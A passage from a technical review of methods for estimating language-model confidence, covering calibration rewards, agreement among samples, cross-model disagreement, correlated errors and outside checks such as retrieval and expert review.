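| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| **70%** | 0.91 | −0.49 | **0.49** |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

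p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The second term penalizes misreporting and is zero only when q equals p. That leaves p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model is also rewarded for giving its best answer.

The reward needs the correctness term because the squared error alone would favour deliberate mistakes. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would receive 0, while an answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would average −0.21. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty would cause a similar problem even with the correctness term. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, given with 10% confidence, would average −0.23, while a deliberate error would still receive 0. The proof shows only which behaviour has the highest average reward, and doesn't guarantee that a model can estimate p or that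 training will find the best policy.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with the usual reward. The table compares RLCR with three signals for answers from the model trained with the usual reward.

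| Signal | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: ECE | Six other sets: AUROC | Six other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, usual reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly improved stated confidence, and much of the improvement in discrimination carried over to other questions. But on HotpotQA, token probability still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, despite its poor calibration. A combined score might have beaten both, but the researchers didn't test one for discrimination. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by also using the confidence the model states while reasoning.

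### A score after the answer or a marker during reasoning

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares stating a confidence score after the answer with writing a marker during the reasoning. For the score, q, the reward is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward multiplied out, so the score experiment is in effect a second test of RLCR, on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

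Before training, the model stated more than 70% confidence in 88.6% of its wrong answers. Afterwards it did so in 3.9%, and accuracy rose slightly. The size of the calibration gain is less certain, because the paper reports the trained model's ECE on 2WikiMultihopQA, one of the question sets, as 0.036 in one comparison and 0.164 in another.

For the marker, the prompt told the model to write a tag meaning "uncertain" whenever it doubted a fact. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples with the tag and then used these rewards:

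| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

They also subtracted up to 2 points for overusing the marker. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model's average score is 3.5p with the marker and 7p − 2 without it, so using the marker gives a higher average score when p is below 57%. The marker is a yes-or-no statement of confidence with a fixed threshold, but it can appear before the model has settled on an answer.

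Across six question sets, the trained model used the marker in about 82% of its wrong responses, up from 46% before training, and in 36% of its right ones, up from 3% (all four rates calculated from the published shares). The marker's AUROC for separating right from wrong responses rose only from about 0.71 to 0.73, so training mostly made the model use the marker more often.

However, the untrained model left out the required final answer line in 41% of its responses, which makes its figures hard to compare with the trained model's. These omissions also explain most of the reported rise in accuracy from 17.7% to 28.5%. Among responses that had an answer line, about 30% were right before training and 29% after.

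The researchers then let each signal trigger a search for evidence before the model answered again. Over 2,500 questions, using the confidence score triggered searches on 48% and produced exact matches on 41.6%. Using the marker triggered searches on 61% and produced exact matches on 40.9%. The untrained model reached 25.9% without searching and 28.4% when it always searched. The researchers attribute the improvement to better-timed searches, but training had also changed how the models answered. A comparison with a trained model that searched equally often, but on randomly chosen questions, would have shown how much the timing mattered.

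### Does training make the signals redundant?

If a model learns to state how much its samples agree, a system that already takes many samples has little reason to ask for that estimate. The estimate would be an imperfect copy of what the system has measured directly, and would help only if it added information about whether the answer is correct.

With only two samples, the copy could still be useful as a second estimate of how consistently the model answers, because averaging two noisy estimates reduces the noise. The benefit should shrink as the system takes more samples.

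Training on correctness leaves more room for a lasting gain from combining the two signals, because the model could learn to doubt answers that it gives consistently but often gets wrong. This training could also make the signals more alike. Correctness and agreement both tend to be low on hard questions, so stated confidence that tracks correctness better will probably track agreement better too. Whether combining the signals becomes more useful depends on which effect is larger.

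The available measurements don't settle whether a model can be trained to state its implicit signal. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* reports that training raised the correlation between stated confidence and the share of sampled answers that were correct from 0.18 to 0.52. That share depends on both the consistency of the answers and their correctness, so the increase doesn't show which of the two the model learned to report.

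Damani and colleagues also examined cases where the RLCR model gives different answers to the same question. They averaged its stated confidence in each answer and added up the averages, which should total at most 100% if only one answer can be right. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but were often higher on other questions. On questions like those in its training, the model therefore tends to state less confidence when its answers vary, as one would expect if stated confidence were becoming more like agreement among its answers.

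The same researchers weighted votes among sampled answers by the model's stated confidence, a method that *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) had tested earlier. On average over seven question sets, this vote chose the right answer more often than a plain majority vote or one weighted by token probabilities. They show the size of the gain only in a graph.

This is the best evidence that the signals remain complementary after training. If stated confidence depended only on how many samples gave the same answer, and rose with that number, the weighted vote would pick the same winner as the plain one, except in ties. The trained statement must therefore contain information that the vote count lacks. With few samples, that information could be just a less noisy estimate of the model's consistency, but with many it would have to be other evidence about which answer is right.

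The voting experiment measures accuracy only after training, so it doesn't show whether training made stated confidence more or less complementary to agreement. None of these studies reports how much stated confidence adds to the AUROC of agreement before and after training. It is therefore still a prediction that training on agreement makes the signals redundant, and that training on correctness does so to a lesser degree. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on agreement and another on correctness, then measuring how much each copy's stated confidence adds to agreement among 2, 10 and 50 samples.

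## What happens when both signals are wrong together?

A combined score can catch an error only if at least one of its signals shows low confidence. Whether that happens depends largely on why the model got the question wrong.

### Four cases

Suppose a system samples five answers to a question, asks the model for its confidence, averages the agreement among the answers with the stated confidence, and answers if the average is at least 0.7. The table gives an invented example of each case.

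| Stated confidence | Agreement | Question | Likely cause | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (30%) | Low (1 of 5) | What was the population of Skagway, Alaska, in 1910? | Missing knowledge | 0.25, abstains |
| High (95%) | Low (2 of 5) | Who won the World Cup in 2023? | Ambiguous question | 0.68, abstains |
| Low (50%) | High (5 of 5) | What is a normal resting heart rate for an adult? | Habitual caution | 0.75, answers |
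| High (95%) | High (5 of 5) | Which planet is closest to Earth on average? | Learned error | 0.98, answers |

On the Skagway question the model is guessing, and either signal alone would have been enough to stop it.

The World Cup question has at least three right answers: Spain in women's football, Australia in men's cricket and South Africa in men's rugby. The system abstains, but it would do better to ask which sport the user means. Agreement is also low when a question has many correct answers ("Name a river in France"), a problem that *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) addresses. A question with one answer and many valid phrasings ("Why is the sky blue?") also lowers agreement unless the system groups samples by meaning. Abstaining is right when the model invents a different answer each time and states high confidence. The combined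 score can't distinguish these causes, because they all produce low agreement and high stated confidence.

On the heart rate question, the model gives the right range every time but states only 50% confidence, perhaps because it was trained to be careful about medicine. The agreement among its answers is enough to keep the answer here, although a threshold of 0.8 would have excluded it.

The planet question gets the highest score of the four, but the model's answer, Venus, is wrong. Although Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet, Mercury is closer on average.

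*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers in a similar way, but uses token probability instead of stated confidence. Chauhan calls errors "entrenched" when they have high probability and recur in every sample, and argues that neither agreement nor token probability can detect them.

### Why a learned falsehood raises both signals

Training a language model raises the probability of the words that come next in its training text. If most passages about Earth's nearest neighbour name Venus, the model will give Venus most of the probability, say 97%. Five sampled answers will then all be Venus 86% of the time. When a user asks how sure the model is, the same parameters produce its reply, and little in them favours another answer, so stated confidence is likely to be high as well. Both signals depend on how strongly training favours an answer, and training can favour a common falsehood as strongly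 as a common truth.

Errors that both signals miss limit what any combination can achieve. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and 12 of its 30 errors have the same mix of scores on both signals as the right answers. Even a combination that removes the other 18 errors without losing a right answer leaves 12 errors among 82 answers, or about 15%. Raising the threshold further withholds right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so the error rate stays there. The best possible AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, because 60% of the errors can be separated perfectly from the right answers and the other 40% only at chance.

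Consistent errors can be common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which 53 graduate students drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often (62%) and was wrong less often when it did (36%), although the two models had similar overall accuracy. Chance alone doesn't explain GPT-4.1's errors, since 28% of the questions produced a confident error for every student who ran them.

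Some of these errors were not learned falsehoods. Ding suspects that the answer key is wrong or ambiguous for some questions, and in some cases the samples agreed on an option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of them. Shuffling the options between samples is therefore an easy way to expose some consistent errors on multiple-choice questions.

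In a separate test of GPT-4.1 mini on 50 GPQA questions, Ding averaged the ranks of agreement, stated confidence and P(True). Agreement alone had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and the combination had 0.30. The combination did better on a measure of abstention, but the sample is too small to show which is better. Ding doesn't report how often wrong answers had both high agreement and high stated confidence, so we can't tell how many errors the combination would miss.

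### Adding disagreement between models

If one model's signals can't expose its own learned errors, other models might. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, which researchers from MIT and elsewhere presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, adds a measure of disagreement between models. The full account is Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They define two terms:

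- *Aleatoric uncertainty* is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's own sampled answers.
- *Epistemic uncertainty* is the average similarity between the model's own answers minus the average similarity between its answers and those of other models.

The sum, which they call total uncertainty, is therefore

total = 1 − average similarity to the other models' answers.

Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they mean the same thing and 0 if they don't. A model wrongly answers Venus in every sample, so its aleatoric uncertainty is 0. If two of four other models always answer Venus and two always answer Mercury, the average similarity to their answers is 0.5. Epistemic uncertainty is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and total uncertainty is also 0.5. If all four always answer Venus, both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are 0, and the error goes undetected.

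The model's own consistency cancels out of the sum. It still affects the sum indirectly, because answers that vary can't all match the other models' answers. Even so, using the sum is closer to replacing one comparison with another than to combining two separate signals.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families) on ten tasks, with 100 prompts each. They compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of the five, so both methods used the same number of answers. The table shows AUROC for six of the tasks, averaged over the models.

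| Task | Own samples only | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.733 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.659 | 0.800 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.817 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.651 |
| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 0.610 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.533 | 0.557 |

The average also rose on the other four tasks: two more question sets, translation from German, and news summaries. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More samples from the same model didn't have this effect. On TriviaQA, 20 samples from Mistral 7B gave an AUROC of 0.76, while one sample from each of the five models gave 0.87.

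The gains in abstention were smaller. When the system answered 80% of the HotpotQA questions, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2%. On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

Total uncertainty also beat a score that combined agreement with stated confidence. Across eight question sets with Mistral 7B, total uncertainty averaged 0.718 and the combination averaged 0.584, below the 0.615 for agreement alone. Mistral 7B is a small, old model, so we can't infer from this how the combination would do with a reasoning model. The researchers also didn't test whether adding stated confidence to total uncertainty would improve it.

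Disagreement with other models can be misleading when those models are worse. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, and its AUROC there fell from 0.727 to 0.626 when the other four were included. Disagreement can also be misleading on open-ended tasks, where good answers may have little in common.

### When other models share the error

Other models expose a falsehood only if they haven't learned it too. They are likely to share it when it is common in text that every developer uses, or when the models were built from the same base model. They are less likely to share a wrong guess about an obscure fact, because nothing in the training data pushes them all towards the same guess. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure will understate uncertainty if the models have similar training data. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large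 language models* (March 2026) quotes Hamidieh as saying that models from different companies worked best.

TruthfulQA comes closest to a direct test in their experiments, because its questions target popular misconceptions. Total uncertainty was barely better than chance there. The researchers attribute this to the variety of valid answers, but shared misconceptions would produce the same result.

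Using models from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the excess over 33% doesn't all come from shared training data. Whatever the cause, a system that relies on disagreement between models would miss these shared errors.

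Ding found a similar pattern across companies after accounting for each model's preference for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

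Other evidence of shared errors is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Models that gave roughly 50% to every question would therefore have highly correlated errors even if they shared no false beliefs.

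### Long answers, agents and medicine

A long answer can contain several of the four cases at once. If a biography makes 20 claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole text has no errors only 36% of the time. One score for the whole biography doesn't show the reader which claim to check.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, combine the signals claim by claim. For each claim, the model writes alternatives that contradict it and rates its confidence in each one separately. If the ratings add up to more than 100%, the method divides the original claim's rating by the total. It then averages the result with agreement among samples. In one of their examples, a model might give 60% to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and 60% to 1990. Rescaling gives 0.6/1.2 = 50% for 1980, and if 40% of samples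 support that year, the combined score is 0.45.

On biographies, the method lowered the calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.055 compared with the best alternative. The correlation between a biography's average score and its factual accuracy was also 0.072 higher. The method works on claims that the model accepts because someone has suggested them, but it does little about falsehoods the model has learned. If a model gives the false answer Venus 95% and Mercury 5%, its ratings already add up to 100%, so the method has little to correct.

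When an agent does a long task, a confident error can also affect every later step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts research by the stage of the agent's work, with 38 papers on planning and tool use and 84 on retrieval and memory. Its categories include stated confidence, token probability, agreement and probes. But a score for a single answer doesn't transfer easily to a chain of actions. If an agent misreads a file at the start, later samples that all begin from that misreading may agree and still be wrong.

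Medicine has a longer record of comparing the signals. In 2024, a clinical team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on open-ended patient cases, with physicians grading the answers. Agreement among 15 samples was generally the best signal for separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of up to 0.79 for diagnosis. Stated confidence was again too high, but with Llama 3 it was the better signal for diagnosis. The team did not combine the signals, and it did not test groups of different models because it considered them too expensive for clinical use. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) extends the comparison to 27 methods based on token probabilities, agreement or stated confidence, using a benchmark of medical consultations.

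### What could catch the remaining errors

Catching a consistent, confident error takes information that the model's answers and confidence don't contain.

| Check | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | A source with the right answer, and a search that finds it |
| Calculation or running code | A question whose answer a program can verify |
| Another model as judge | Relevant knowledge that the first model lacks |
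| Probe | Access to hidden states, and training examples that include confident errors |
| Expert review | Time to check answers that the score has accepted |

Retrieval suits questions with an authoritative source, such as the text of a law. It works less well if the search returns the same misconception the model learned. Retrieval may also distort stated confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search make agents systematically overconfident, so a developer who adds retrieval should recalibrate the score.

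A judge model helps most when it has more factual knowledge than the model it checks. In Chauhan's tests on TriviaQA, GPT-4o judged the much smaller Llama 3 8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for agreement. For GPT-4o's own answers, the best judge reached only 0.65, no better than agreement.

No judge did well on 500 unanswerable questions, to which the three models gave confident fabrications about 90% of the time. The best judge for each model had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.58. Chauhan attributes such failures to fabrications that the model repeats in every sample. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though, the agreement measure used to sort the errors gave every question the same score, so it can't show that these models repeated themselves. Chauhan recommends that a system send questions outside its scope to refusal or retrieval before it scores any answer, and this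 recommendation doesn't depend on that explanation.

A probe on an early layer of Llama 3 8B reached 0.63 on the same questions, while a probe on the final layer performed at chance. Hidden states may therefore contain some evidence that the outputs lack, but the test included only 36 acceptable responses.

If developers save money by having experts review only low-scoring answers, they will miss the errors that a combined score can't detect. In the earlier example, 12 of 82 accepted answers were wrong. At that rate, an expert who checked 100 randomly chosen accepted answers would find about 15 errors. The developer could use the results to estimate the remaining error rate and identify the topics that need retrieval or another outside check.
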